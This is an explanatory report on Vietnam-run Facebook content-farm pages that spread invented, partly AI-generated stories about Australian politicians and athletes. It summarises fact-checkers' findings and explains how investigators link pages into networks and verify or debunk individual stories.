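# Vietnam-run Facebook pages and AI-generated disinformation about Australian politics

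## What the reports found

Since the middle of 2025, people in Vietnam have been using Facebook pages to publish invented stories about Australian athletes and politicians. The posts lead to ad-filled websites with longer versions of the stories, many of them apparently AI-generated. Most of what the public knows about the pages comes from AFP, a Paris-based international news agency; AAP FactCheck, a unit of Australia's national news agency, Australian Associated Press (AAP), which has written about such pages since October 2025; and ABC NEWS Verify, the verification team of the public broadcaster, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. AFP and AAP FactCheck also take part in the fact-checking programme of Meta, which owns Facebook.

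A Facebook page is a public profile for an organisation, a topic or a public figure. One or more administrators run it. They can post from the page and change its settings, and followers usually cannot see who they are. Anyone can follow a page, and its posts then appear in that person's feed, the stream of material that Facebook's software picks for each user. Facebook also publishes a transparency record for each page, which lists its creation date, its former names and the countries its administrators appear to be in. Reporters who write that people in Vietnam run a page are nearly always relying on this record.

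The reporting also refers repeatedly to content farms and disinformation. A content farm produces large amounts of cheap material to earn money from clicks, views or advertising. Disinformation is false material spread by people who know it is false or who invented it, whether their motive is money or politics.

### AFP's investigation

AFP published its findings on 15 April 2026. *‘Industrial’ clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics*, by Chen, Romero and Heung, describes more than a dozen pages about sport and "human interest", with names such as "Swimming Secrets" and "Tennis Triumph". The pages started in mid-2025 and looked like the work of fans. They posted updates on athletes with some falsehoods among them, and some posts were shared thousands of times.

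One of the false stories claimed that Mollie O'Callaghan, an Australian swimmer with five Olympic gold medals, would give up the next Olympics if a transgender athlete could compete. AAP FactCheck had dealt with a version of this story six months earlier. Elmas found in *Fake posts stir up fears of Aust Olympic swimming boycott* (2025) that a page called Swimming Life had claimed O'Callaghan insultingly refused to swim against Lia Thomas, an American transgender swimmer, at the 2028 Games. Another page, Swim Hub, added that the Australian Sports Commission backed her and that the whole country might stay away. The commission denied it, and Swimming Australia, the sport's national body, said O'Callaghan had never given an interview about transgender athletes. Thomas was already ineligible, because the sport's world governing body had barred her and other trans athletes from elite women's events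 in 2022, and she lost a legal challenge to that decision in 2024. Copies of the claim on other pages still drew several million views.

Several of the pages AFP examined, with tens of thousands of followers, later switched from sport to posting only about Australian national politics. People who had followed them for sports news, such as swimming, then got political stories instead.

Chen and colleagues report that the pages drew mainly on in-fighting in the conservative coalition and the rise of One Nation, Senator Pauline Hanson's far-right party. The coalition, whose largest member is the Liberal Party, opposes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's Labor government. Sussan Ley led the opposition in December 2025, amid talk of a challenge to her leadership, and Angus Taylor was leader by the end of March 2026. One Nation's support surged in late 2025 after more than 30 years at the fringes,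 according to Anthony Klan, who writes for the independent outlet The Klaxon and is openly hostile to the party. In late November, the Senate, the upper house of parliament, suspended Hanson for wearing a burqa in the chamber.

The same few people recur in the stories. They include Penny Wong, the Malaysian-born foreign minister; Fatima Payman, a Western Australian senator who was elected for Labor in 2022 and is now the only senator from her own party, Australia's Voice; Peta Credlin, a television presenter; and Andrew Hastie, a Liberal member of parliament. In a common plot, Hanson, Hastie or Credlin exposes, sues or humiliates Albanese, Wong or Payman, often on live television.

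AFP singled out a false claim that Hanson had launched a $12 million lawsuit against the Labor Party, which was among the most widespread on the pages. Identical posts about the lawsuit appeared on swimming and tennis pages. Another post described Hanson reading out Wong's record "on live TV" on CNN, and commenters cheered Hanson and wrote that it was time for Wong to "go home". The linked websites mixed several languages and had some titles in Vietnamese. The pages' transparency records listed several administrators in Vietnam, while their contact details pointed to American hotels and casinos. AFP ran the articles through several AI detection tools, which rated them as probably machine-written.

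Chen and colleagues report that AFP could not independently verify the origin of the pages and websites. The records suggest that the administrators are in Vietnam, but do not show who they are, whom they work for, or who owns the websites that the posts lead to. A One Nation spokesperson nonetheless called the pages foreign interference. Meta removed 13 pages in March, after AFP asked it for comment.

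### From the feed to the advertisements

*Albanese, Dutton 'court battle' is a work of fiction* (Elmas, 2025) traces one story from a Facebook post to the website. The post came from Swim Aquatics and Super Swimming, two pages that had previously published false stories about swimmers. In the post, former Liberal leader Peter Dutton accuses Prime Minister Anthony Albanese before an "INTERNATIONAL COURT" of paying other parliamentarians for their votes. Less than five minutes later, Albanese replies with a short tweet that takes the controversy to "unprecedented levels". The passage Elmas quotes does not include the tweet.

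Readers who want to know what Albanese is said to have written must follow a link in the comments to a supposed blog, most of it in Italian. The blog continues the story at length, with a solemn statement by Dutton and a dismissive reply by Albanese. The court case did not exist, and Elmas found no record of either man's words. The post appears to be intended to bring readers to the blog, and experts had told AAP FactCheck that sites of this kind can be full of advertisements and even scams. Within days the Dutton posts had hundreds of thousands of views, and users had reshared them widely in Facebook groups critical of the government, where they could reach people who had never heard of Swim Aquatics.

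The posts encourage clicks by withholding information. Those about the tennis player Alex de Minaur ended with lines such as "a shocking statement was issued", and readers had to click to see the statement. Many posts also start with something true. AAP FactCheck's *No, Hanson has not called for Apple to remove LGBTQI apps* debunks a post of 8 December 2025 that opened with two real policies, the national ban on social media for under-16s and a ban on smartphones in Sydney classrooms. The post then falsely claimed that Albanese had asked people to charge their phones less and that Hanson had replied that the prime minister wanted people "to suffer".

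The pages reuse the same stories with different names. In September 2026, more than a dozen pages posted a story in which Payman called the breakfast television host Natalie Barr a racist in an interview that never took place. Elmas, in *Foreign disinformation pages target Australian senator*, found a similar story on a page called Rylan's Realm, with the British television personality Rylan Clark in Barr's place. Quality control is poor. Elmas (2026), in *Foreign disinformation pages target Hanson, Hastie*, followed a link from a post claiming that Hastie had evidence that could put Albanese in prison for 30 years. The link led to an article, perhaps unread by whoever posted it, that called the claim a "fabricated piece of political misinformation".

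### How the reporting unfolded

AFP's report came roughly halfway through a longer run of discoveries, most of them by AAP FactCheck.

- October 2025: Nine days after the first O'Callaghan fact check, Atkinson (2025), in *World record holder O'Callaghan targeted again in fake news*, reported a second fake quote from Swim Hub, in which the swimmer refuses to take part in a Pride event. A day later Smale (2025) reported for the ABC that Swimming Australia had asked Meta to take down fake quotes from another swimmer, Kyle Chalmers.

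- December 2025: The swimming pages turned to politics. Elmas (2025), in *Fabricated quotes fuel false claims about Hanson, Albanese*, found more than 30 recent posts about politicians on Swim Aquatics, Super Swimming and Swim Hub. In one, Hanson takes Albanese to court in the United States over her suspension from the Senate. Then, on 14 December, attackers killed at least 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney. AAP FactCheck's *Disinformation operation targets Bondi terrorist attack* records that Vietnam-run pages soon had Hanson threatening to strip millions of Muslims of their citizenship.

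- January 2026: The subject changed to tennis just before the Australian Open. Dirga (2026), in *Disinformation pages serve fake quotes from Aussie tennis star*, describes posts in which de Minaur blames Albanese for his defeat by the Polish player Hubert Hurkacz. De Minaur had won that match.

- March 2026: ABC News Verify examined 20 overseas pages. Two of them, Down Under Daily and Strength in Principle, dated only from January and had published Australian fake news from the start; others were years old and had earlier aimed at other countries. On 31 March Reinwald (2026), in *The fake political news pages fooling countless Aussies*, described three pages that posed as news outlets, one of them under the name of the national daily The Australian. After they had Hanson collapse in parliament, so many worried people contacted her office that she put out a denial.

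- April 2026: AFP published on the 15th. Five days later came AAP FactCheck's *Aussies targeted by fake reports of political squabbles*, about a page with the name Pet Happiness Club. It had staged a parliamentary clash between Payman and Taylor, who sit in different chambers.

- May and June 2026: The next wave imitated football fans. Banfield (2026), in *Disinformation pages concoct AFL rainbow rift*, checked a page for supporters of the Richmond club in the AFL, the Australian rules league. By June Reinwald and Banfield (2026), in *Foreign disinformation operation targeting footy fans*, had dozens of such pages, for the AFL and for the NRL, the rugby league competition. Some announced the deaths of living men. Friends and former teammates of Nathan Merritt, a retired player with terminal cancer, came across a "family statement" that he had died. In the same month Lee (2026), in *Foreign-linked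 disinformation page targets NZ politics*, reported a page of the same type in New Zealand.

- August to November 2026: More pages appeared in AAP FactCheck's reports, many with the names of would-be news services. 365 Daily News began posting about Australian politics in August, according to Elmas, in *Foreign disinformation network targets Australians with fake breaking news*, and more than a dozen other pages duplicated its posts. One of its inventions had Albanese call Credlin an "insult to Australian values". In October, as Elmas reported in *Foreign disinformation operators fake Pauline Hanson health scare*, four pages gave Hanson an unspecified illness, and readers sent her their prayers. On 27 November Driver, in *AI images of double-amputee MP spread by disinformation pages*, described the latest case. Helen Haines, a federal member of parliament, had lost both legs after a vehicle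 struck her outside her office in October. AUS Daily News, a page with administrators in Vietnam, published AI-generated pictures of her in a wheelchair outside a court, denouncing the man accused of the attack. She had made no public appearance since.

### Several sets of pages, owners unknown

The reports describe at least six sets of pages, which different reporters grouped at different times. These sets are not necessarily part of one operation, although some of the headlines give that impression.

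| Pages | Reported by | Number | Examples | Where administrators appear to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports and human-interest pages | Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | More than a dozen | Swimming Secrets, Tennis Triumph | Vietnam |
| Swimming pages | Elmas, December 2025 | Three | Swim Aquatics, Super Swimming, Swim Hub | Vietnam |
| Mixed fake-news pages | ABC News Verify, March 2026 | 20 | Unique Mystery, Down Under Daily | Mostly Vietnam; some in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and the United States |
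| Imitation news outlets | Reinwald, March 2026 | Three | Australia Times, The Australian Bulletin | Vietnam and Indonesia; unclear for Australia Times |
| Football fan pages | Reinwald and Banfield, June 2026 | Dozens | Rooster Pride Hub, Lions Fanclub | Mostly Vietnam; also the Philippines, Bangladesh and Russia |
| Later political pages | Elmas, October 2026 | More than a dozen | 365 Daily News, Mood Space | Vietnam for 365 Daily News and Mood Space |

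The groups all have administrators in Vietnam, target the same few politicians, and send readers to a website full of advertisements. The pages AFP tracked and the swimming pages AAP reported on both carried the O'Callaghan story. A few page names also appear in more than one report. AFP mentions that AU News Today, which began posting Australian political news in mid-February 2026, mirrored the pages it had tracked. AAP FactCheck's *Outback child's killing exploited by foreign Facebook pages* later reported that the same page had invented a police breakthrough in a child's abduction. The name Australia Times appears among the imitation news outlets in March and again in October among the pages that copied 365 Daily News.

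None of this establishes that the pages have a common owner. AFP calls the pages in AAP's March investigation a "similar" network and does not treat them as part of the network it investigated. The story about Hastie and the 30-year prison term was on The Viral Brief in June, and Elmas's *Foreign-run page spreads political disinformation* documents its reappearance on Mood Space in September. But strangers also copy the pages' text. Elmas found Indonesian users reposting it to make money from the outrage. Two pages with the same story may have the same owner or buy from the same supplier, or one may have copied the other.

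For the same reason, the figures in the table can't be added up to give a total. Two reporters may have counted some of the same pages, and an unknown number of pages haven't been counted at all. Timothy Graham, who studies disinformation at Queensland University of Technology, told ABC NEWS Verify he would wager that the 20 pages in its count were "the tip of the iceberg".

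## How to tell who runs a page and which pages belong together

Counting the operations that target Australia requires first working out which pages belong together. A set of pages is a network if evidence indicates that the same people run them (common control) or that they get their stories from the same source (common supply). A shared topic isn't enough, because Australian politics has few prominent figures, and any two content farms that cover it will eventually write about Hanson and Albanese.

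An investigator usually starts with a page's transparency record, then checks its contact details and any claim about who authorised it, follows its links, and compares it with other pages. Reinwald's March 2026 investigation for AAP FactCheck includes all four steps and covers the three pages that posed as news outlets: The Australian, Australia Times and The Australian Bulletin.

### Reading the transparency record

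Anyone on Facebook can open the record from the page itself. In the record for The Australian, Reinwald found that the page had 12 administrators in Vietnam and had once been a fan page for the British soap opera Emmerdale. The fan-page history alone shows that the page does not belong to the national newspaper of the same name. The other two records were less helpful. Both pages had changed names several times, and many of the old names also referred to Emmerdale. The Australian Bulletin had administrators in Vietnam and Indonesia, but the details for Australia Times were unclear.

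The creation date is the most reliable entry in a page's record, but the page may be much older than the operation now using it. Some of the 20 pages that ABC News Verify examined were years old and had only recently started posting about Australia. A recent creation date also proves little, because new pages for ordinary clubs and shops have one too.

A page's former names show what it used to be about and often which country it addressed. They don't show whether the same people have always run it, because pages change hands. *Conspiracy Clickbait* (2022), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, describes at least 49 Facebook groups and pages, linked to people in Vietnam, that shared plagiarised political content. They used material from the American conspiracy theory QAnon, apparently to attract real followers in the United States. ISD notes that there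 is a lucrative black market in second-hand pages and groups, and thinks the network was probably building up its pages to sell. A buyer gets a page's old names along with its followers. The Emmerdale names therefore point to the people who ran the fan page, who may not be the people who later invented Hanson's collapse in parliament.

The entry for the administrators' countries gives only the number of administrators in each country. The Disinformation Observer (2026) wrote in *This Week In Disinformation 28 June* that "twelve people in Hanoi" ran The Australian, but Reinwald reported only that they were in Vietnam. The newsletter seems to have placed them in Hanoi because FbTarget, a company whose page-management software comes up later in Reinwald's article, is based there.

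The record shows only that 12 accounts appear to be in Vietnam, not how many people are behind them, because one person can hold several accounts. When Facebook removed 13 accounts and 10 pages aimed at Myanmar, which it traced to Myanmar and Vietnam, it said that the people behind them had used fake accounts to manage the pages. In a newsletter for Indicator, a publication about digital deception, the journalist Craig Silverman says he found 95 pages that regularly posted made-up headlines. Meta removed 81 of them, either because fake accounts managed them or because they posed as American while posting about politics and social issues. The Vietnamese network that ISD described also used hacked accounts, so an account on the list may belong to someone who has lost control of it.

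Knowing the correct country of a page's administrators doesn't show who employs them. *Incident Alert 0085* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes Moldavian Calendar, a Facebook page that posed as an independent news source while promoting the agenda of Ilan Shor, a fugitive pro-Russian politician. Four of its administrators were in Thailand and one was in Russia. Their location does not show that Thailand was meddling in Moldovan politics, just as having an administrator in Vietnam does not show that the Vietnamese government or any particular Vietnamese company is involved in a page.

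A blank or unclear entry, like the one for Australia Times, is not evidence for or against a page. Advertisers also often leave gaps in what they disclose about themselves. Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, studied pages that advertised false and deepfaked political content to Canadians during the 2025 federal election. Nearly 40 per cent of the advertisers disclosed no location, and none of the others said they were in Canada.

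### Checking contact details and authorisation lines

Administrators enter a page's contact details themselves, so the address or telephone number may be false. The pages AFP investigated gave the details of American hotels and casinos, which had no visible connection with Australian swimming. An investigator can check such details by calling the number or writing to the address. If the hotel doesn't recognise the page, that is useful to know, but it shows only that the details are false.

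False or odd details are stronger evidence that pages belong together when several pages share them. The pages The Australian, Australia Times and The Australian Bulletin each listed an email address ending in @fbtarget.com. Three unrelated Australian newsrooms would be very unlikely to share a little-known Vietnamese mail domain.

Reinwald reports only that the three pages' email addresses have the same ending, which is weaker evidence of a common operator than a shared complete address. If all three pages listed the same complete address, whoever reads that mailbox would presumably be responsible for all of them. But millions of unrelated people have addresses ending in @gmail.com. FbTarget's domain is far rarer, but the company's product lets users operate several Facebook pages at once, schedule posts, manage inboxes and hide comments. If it also gives its customers email addresses, three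 separate customers could have the same ending.

The Facebook page The Australian also had a line naming the Australian Christian Lobby, a conservative campaign group. It resembled the line in Australian political advertisements that names the person or organisation that authorised them. The lobby told AAP FactCheck that it had no knowledge of the page. Its denial fits everything else known about the page, from the administrators in Vietnam to the soap opera, and nothing else published points to the lobby, although an organisation caught behind a fake newspaper would also deny involvement.

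An authorisation that the named organisation disowns is good evidence of deceit, since someone had to choose the name and put it there, but it doesn't identify that person. A confirmed authorisation would have been much more useful, because it would have given investigators an Australian organisation to question about the page.

### Following the links

The three pages put a link to an outside website in the comments under each post. *Vietnam disinformation pages masquerade as Australian news sites* (Reinwald, 2026), a shorter fact check published on the same day as the investigation, found that all the links led to soapspoiler.net, a site full of advertisements and more false stories. The name, which has no obvious connection to Australian politics, would fit a site that used to serve fans of the soap opera Emmerdale.

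The pages' links to the website are probably the best single piece of evidence in the case. A website's owner earns the advertising income from its visitors, so a competitor would have no reason to send readers there several times a day. The links also fit with separate evidence from the pages' former names, since the pages and the website both seem to have changed subject from a Yorkshire village to the Australian parliament.

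The owner of soapspoiler.net might instead have paid separate page operators for each reader they sent to the site. The pages would then have had different administrators, but they would still count as a network because they would have depended on the same supply of stories.

Links to different websites are weak evidence that two pages have different owners. The pages may well have the same owner, because one company can own many sites. Szeto, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit*, connected a network of Facebook pages and websites to a single Vietnamese company, HTV. Downes (2026), in *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit*, quotes their statement that links on the company's pages take users to "one of HTV's many websites".

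Investigators therefore look beyond the website's address. The contact page of soapspoiler.net again named FbTarget, along with Bee Up, another Vietnamese company that manages fan pages. Neither replied to AAP FactCheck's questions. Ken Gamble, a cybercrime investigator at the Sydney firm IFW Global, told AAP FactCheck that a company isn't necessarily behind the pages just because its marketing platform or domain is linked to them, since third parties anywhere in the world can use these tools.

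The advertising identifier in a website's code often reveals more about who runs the site than its contact page does. Many sites get their advertisements through an ad exchange, an automated market that places ads on websites the advertiser hasn't individually chosen. To be paid, a site's owner needs an account, and the account's identifier usually appears in the site's code or in a public file beside it. If two websites have the same identifier, their earnings go to the same account, which suggests a common owner even when the sites have different names and designs. The main exception is an agency that sells advertising space for many unrelated clients under its own identifier, so an investigator has to rule this out before concluding that the sites are connected.

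### Comparing pages and grading the links

An investigator who suspects that several pages belong together can compare their posts. The Facebook page The Australian posted an average of 11 times a day from the beginning of March, almost always with false stories about Australian politics, and the other two pages published identical content at the same time. The posting rate isn't suspicious by itself, since busy newsrooms post as often, but it gave Reinwald many posts to compare.

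The timing matters more than the wording, because someone who copies a post by hand has to see it first, so the copy appears minutes or days later. Pages that keep publishing the same text at the same moment must be getting it from the same place or using software that copies automatically. Reinwald's shorter fact check describes the posts on Australia Times only as "almost identical", perhaps because some versions differed in detail. Investigators using this kind of evidence should save each post with its time of publication, because Meta or the administrators may remove the original.

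The Disinformation Observer concludes from the simultaneous posts, the shared contact email domain and the shared website that the three pages are a small network run "from a single control point". This is the most likely explanation, but some of the evidence may not be independent. If FbTarget sells page-management software to many customers, that software could explain both the email domain and the simultaneous posts. The website and the Emmerdale history don't depend on the software in the same way, and they are the main evidence for a single operator.

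The transparency records would not have been enough to connect the pages. One page listed administrators in Vietnam, another listed them in Vietnam and Indonesia, and the third page's record was unclear. Sorting pages by country alone would have grouped The Australian with hundreds of pages that may be unrelated to it, and might have left out Australia Times.

The table below ranks the usual kinds of link between pages by how strongly each suggests that the same person or group runs the pages. The ranks assume that nothing else is known about the pages. Several independent links of moderate strength can outweigh a single strong one.

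| Link between pages | Strength | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The same administrator accounts | Very strong | A freelancer works for several owners, or someone has hacked the accounts |
| The same full email address or telephone number | Strong | One agency handles messages for several clients, or the details are stolen |
| Websites with the same advertising identifier | Strong | An agency sells advertising for unrelated sites |
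| Every post leads to the same website | Fairly strong | The site's owner pays independent pages for readers |
| Email addresses at the same small company | Moderate | The company provides addresses to its customers |
| Identical posts at the same moment, again and again | Moderate | The pages buy from one supplier or copy automatically |
| The same creation and renaming dates | Moderate | Chance, or a seller who prepared the pages for different buyers |
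| One story template with different names | Weak | Someone copied the story and changed the names |
| Similar page names, or administrators in the same country | Weak | Many operators follow the same fashion |
| The same text at different times | Very weak | Anyone can copy a public post |

The strongest link between pages is a shared administrator, but normally only Meta can see this, because the public record gives the number of administrators and not their identities. Outsiders can compare dates instead, as in a case from Myanmar. DFRLab's *Facebook shut down commercial disinformation network based in Myanmar and Vietnam* examined six pages from a network in which Facebook had found fake accounts. The pages posed as independent sources of news for telecom customers. Two were created on 14 December 2018 and another two on 7 March 2019. The December pair, Myanmar Telecom Promotions and Myanmar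 Internet & Telecom News, were also renamed on the same day, 10 March 2019, and the records of two of the pages showed the same number of administrators in the same location.

DFRLab treated these matches as "an indication of possible coordinated activity", which is a reasonable reading of dates alone. The pages' likes also rose together and then abruptly stopped rising, and Myanmar Internet & Telecom News gained likes rapidly before it had posted anything. DFRLab concluded that someone might have artificially inflated the numbers. It compared the likes using CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for following public posts that the company closed in 2024.

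Page names belong near the bottom of the table because they are weak evidence that pages are connected. During the 2025 Canadian election, Lavigne and colleagues followed a network in which the number of identified pages grew from more than 40 to 83 in one week. The pages shared features with an estimated 3.8 million manipulative pages worldwide that the research group Reset Tech had documented, but the researchers wrote that naming conventions did not conclusively link the two. The same caution applies to Australian pages, since anyone can use words such as "Daily", "Brief" and "Times".

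### How copying can pass for coordination

365 Daily News, the Vietnam-run page that took up Australian politics in August 2026, is a good test of the weaker kinds of evidence. It published the story of Albanese's insult to Credlin on 26 September. Elmas found near-identical posts on 12 other pages:

- Mood Space, Open Diary, Grounded Politics and Open Signal
- The Viral Brief, Daily Observer, The Daily Brief and Zypher Brief
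- Future Cinema, Australia Times, Emerald Chronicle and Gaming Video

Elmas describes all 13 as one network, but matching text alone doesn't prove common control. The same fact check describes Indonesian users who copy these stories for money. Their posts match the wording of 365 Daily News as closely as Mood Space's do, yet Elmas treats them as outsiders copying the operation's material.

According to Elmas, several Indonesian accounts had posted the text in April, five months before 365 Daily News did and four months before the page started posting about Australian politics. If the month is right, 365 Daily News reused an older story, which might have come from another page under the same control, from a supplier with many customers or from a stranger's post. The page with the most visible version of a story isn't necessarily its source, and an investigator who starts there can easily get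 the direction of copying wrong.

A second story, posted by 365 Daily News on 9 September, allows another check. In it, Hanson questions Wong about an $82 million "government funding controversy" at Senate Estimates, the hearings where senators examine government spending. Elmas names seven pages that posted near-identical versions, including Aussie Vibes, Pacific Ledger and The Daily Brief. Of the seven, only The Daily Brief is also among the 12 pages that posted the Credlin story.

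The two lists are almost entirely different, although Elmas gives the names as examples and the full lists may overlap more. If one operator sent every story to every page, the lists should be nearly the same. But an operator could also divide stories among its pages, perhaps to make them look less like copies of each other. Or several operators could be choosing from a common stock of stories. We can't tell from the text which of these explanations is right.

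Other evidence could show whether the pages belong together. An investigator would open the link under each of the 19 posts and note the website and its advertising identifier. If the links on Mood Space and Open Diary lead to the same site as those on 365 Daily News, or to sites that pay into the same account, the case for a network becomes much stronger. Copyists who want to earn money have little reason to keep a link to someone else's advertisements. Publication times to the minute would also help, as would the creation and renaming dates in the transparency records. Elmas's fact check links to saved copies of the posts, so other people can make part of this comparison even if Facebook takes the pages down.

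The Australia Times page in this case may connect the March network with the later one if it is the same page as the one in Reinwald's case. A matching name isn't enough to establish that, because different Facebook pages can have the same name. The page's numerical identifier, which stays the same when the page is renamed, would settle whether it is the same page. Even if it is, it could have been sold between March and September. Confirming that the owner is the same is harder, and the page's links would be the place to start.

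Administrators' countries are also hard to interpret. In September Elmas attributed the invented quarrel between Payman and Natalie Barr to a network run from Vietnam and the Philippines. One business may employ people in both countries, as the record for The Australian Bulletin suggests for Vietnam and Indonesia, or people in one country may be copying people in the other. The first explanation is more likely if a single page has administrators in both countries, since copyists wouldn't normally have access to the page they copy. If each page has administrators in only one country, either explanation is possible.

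A careful report should choose terms that its evidence can support. Elmas, in *Disinformation pages target former prime minister with phoney corruption scandal*, attributes a November story, in which Credlin demands that Kevin Rudd give back $120 million, to a "foreign-run disinformation network". The transparency record can support "foreign-run", but "network" requires one of the better links in the table, and "operation" in the singular requires even stronger evidence. Silverman (2025), in *Celebrity slop*, describes a "loose network" of American celebrity hoax pages that "appears to be primarily based in Vietnam". This wording is a little vague, but it fits the evidence and lets readers see that nobody has identified an owner.

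### The Canadian study of 340 pages

An investigator can compare a few pages by hand. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Canadian Digital Media Research Network, compared 340 pages, run mainly from Vietnam. It found them by starting with an investigation in Canada and following the connections abroad. The pages had published 355,296 posts since 2025, an average of roughly 1,045 each.

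On their busiest day, 4 May 2026, the 340 pages published 3,919 posts. If all of them were active that day, they published an average of 11 to 12 posts each, about as many as The Australian did on an average day in March. The median page had 11,000 followers, and the pages' posts had drawn more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares in total.

The researchers argue that the pages are coordinated because people created and renamed them in synchronised batches, and because the same stories recurred across the network. These stories often followed a template with a different public figure in the main role, including politicians from opposing parties. The Australian pages also reuse stories in this way. The story about Payman and Barr had a British version with Rylan Clark.

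Batches are better evidence than templates, but in such a large collection some dates will match by accident. If 340 pages were created independently, on days spread evenly over two years, about 79 of the 57,630 possible pairs would share a creation date by chance. A few dozen matching pairs would therefore not show that the pages belong to a network. Requiring a second matching date makes chance matches much rarer. If each page was also renamed once, on a random day in those two years, the expected number of pairs sharing both dates would be only about 0.1.

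Real pages don't appear evenly over time, so these figures are only a rough guide. They do show why it matters that the Canadian pages changed their names together as well as starting together, and why DFRLab's pair from Myanmar, which shared both dates, was more interesting than a pair sharing only one. Pages created in batches could still come from a wholesaler who prepares them in bulk and sells them to different customers, the kind of trade that ISD described in 2022. The repeated stories make this less likely, since the buyers would also have to get their material from the same source. In that case, the pages would share a supplier even if different people controlled them.

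A shared story template alone is weak evidence that two pages belong together, and AI has made it weaker. A language model can rewrite a story about one politician to be about another in seconds, so a shared plot no longer implies that both pages have access to the same original file. A distinctive mistake that remains after the rewriting, such as the wrong parliamentary chamber or a name left over from an earlier version, is stronger evidence, but it may only show that one page copied from the other.

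The researchers also checked 5,894 posts from the pages that covered Canadian news and found 54 per cent of them false or unsupported. Most of these combined a real topic with an invented quote, an invented statistic or a dramatised account of something that never happened. The sample is less than 2 per cent of the network's output and comes only from those pages, so the percentage doesn't describe all 340 pages. Almost half the posts were not found to be false or unsupported, so one accurate post isn't enough for an investigator to clear a page.

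The study lists Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe as the network's targets, but not Australia. Its counts therefore don't show how many pages are aimed at Australians, and it is not evidence that the Australian pages belong to the same network. They may still belong to it, since an investigation that starts in Canada will tend to find pages connected with Canada and could miss an Australian branch. Checking this would mean comparing the 340 pages and their websites with those in the AFP and AAP FactCheck reports, looking for shared identifiers and destinations rather than similar stories.

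Such a comparison became more necessary during 2026, as investigators in other countries published their own totals. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) reports on a Belgian and Dutch investigation that found more than 750 pages and almost a million posts over two years. BeeUp apparently ran many of the pages. Lead Stories, an American fact-checking organisation that contributed to the investigation, had also found at least 300 pages aimed at Americans. It lists AAP FactCheck's March investigation among similar findings abroad, which it cautiously describes as concerning "the network (or ones similar to it)".

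The 750 pages and the Canadian 340 both include pages for European readers, so adding the two figures could count some pages twice. Such networks can also be based outside Vietnam. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) links Cambodia to a network of more than 500 Facebook pages, with 2.8 million combined followers, and 39 websites posing as American news outlets.

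## How to check a story and judge whether AI wrote it

Not every story on a Vietnam-run page is false. Lavigne and colleagues judged 54 per cent of 5,894 Canadian posts false or unsupported, so a checker has to look at each story separately.

Whether AI wrote a story is a separate question from whether the story is true. Summers's *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images* describes Aussie News Today, a page run from Sri Lanka that reported real events but passed off AI-generated pictures as photographs from the scene. People invented quotations long before language models existed, so a fake quotation does not show that AI wrote the story. It is usually easier to establish that a story is false than that AI wrote it, and for most readers whether it is false matters more.

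### Checking whether the story is true

A checker first writes down who is supposed to have said what, to whom, where and when. Many of the posts are specific about the setting, often parliament or a television studio, but vague about the date.

Stories set in Parliament are convenient to check because it publishes official transcripts. In the $82 million story that 365 Daily News posted in September 2026, Hanson pointed to documents about overseas grants and consultancy payments at Senate Estimates. Elmas checked the schedule of Estimates transcripts and found no hearings in September. The story could still have been based on a real exchange from an earlier round of hearings, but Elmas also found no record of Hanson ever questioning Wong at Estimates about the $82 million.

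Parliament also keeps a record of bills. In March 2026 The Australian Bulletin claimed that Barnaby Joyce, a One Nation member of parliament, had tabled a bill to keep dual citizens and people born overseas out of parliamentary positions. Reinwald found no trace of it in the transcripts. Months later, Mood Space posted a story about a similar bill. Elmas (2026), in *Disinformation accounts concoct fake Hanson-Albanese TV debate*, found that Joyce had introduced only one bill that year, to strip citizenship from Australians convicted of terrorism offences. The constitution already bars dual citizens from federal parliament, and Joyce lost his seat under that rule in 2017, so that part of the invented bill would have been unnecessary.

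Readers can check other kinds of story against different records. The swimming pages claimed that searchers looking for Gus Lamont, a four-year-old missing in South Australia, had found a secret bunker and a rusty suitcase. Elmas compared the claim with an official police statement, which mentioned neither.

The next step is to search for the quotation in reliable reporting. AAP FactCheck often writes that there are "no credible reports" of an event and then gives the verdict "False". This is justified for a live television debate between the prime minister and Hanson, because thousands of people would have watched it, newspapers would have covered it, and a recording would exist. A lack of reports is weaker evidence when the supposed remark was private or the event was small. When a story claimed that Hanson had announced a donation of almost $500,000 at a gala in Canberra, Elmas was therefore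 right to check Hanson's and One Nation's social media as well. Neither had mentioned the donation, although a politician who gives away that much money normally would.

Checkers should also search for the quotation without the speaker's name, because other posts may attribute it to someone else. In the invented debate, which Mood Space posted on 19 August, Hanson told Albanese to "Shut your dirty mouth". Elmas found a post from 14 July in which the American senator Mark Kelly said this to Vice-President JD Vance, and one from 20 August in which the British politician Rupert Lowe said it to Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London. Three politicians on three continents are unlikely to have used the same insult within six weeks, so these matches are much better evidence of invention than an empty search result.

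The football pages recycle quotations in the same way. AAP FactCheck's *Collingwood AFL stars targeted by foreign disinformation operation* found that a Collingwood coach's supposed attack on biased officials had also been attributed to coaches and players elsewhere. AAP FactCheck's *Foreign AFL disinformation operation targets Hawthorn Hawks fans* describes posts announcing that several clubs had each lost a devoted female supporter, all of which mention "her years of dedication".

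A search may also find a real remark that resembles the fake one. The swimming pages falsely claimed that Albanese had announced a $1.5 million gift to a charity, the St Vincent de Paul Society, with the words "DON'T WORRY, I WON'T LEAVE ANYONE BEHIND". Elmas notes that Albanese has used "no one left behind" as a general principle. But he did not say this sentence, and he announced no donation to the charity that month. The resemblance may be why the quotation sounds plausible.

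Asking the person named in a story sometimes settles immediately whether it is true. When Tui Kamikamica, a Melbourne Storm rugby league player, was in hospital with a suspected stroke, a viral post announced in the club's name that he had died. Reinwald and Banfield pointed out that he had since talked to AAP about his surgery and recovery. Families are also worth asking, since their statements may be invented. *Disinformation spammers target Australia swimmers and tennis stars* (Elmas, 2026) reports fake family statements about several athletes, including the swimmer Emma McKeon.

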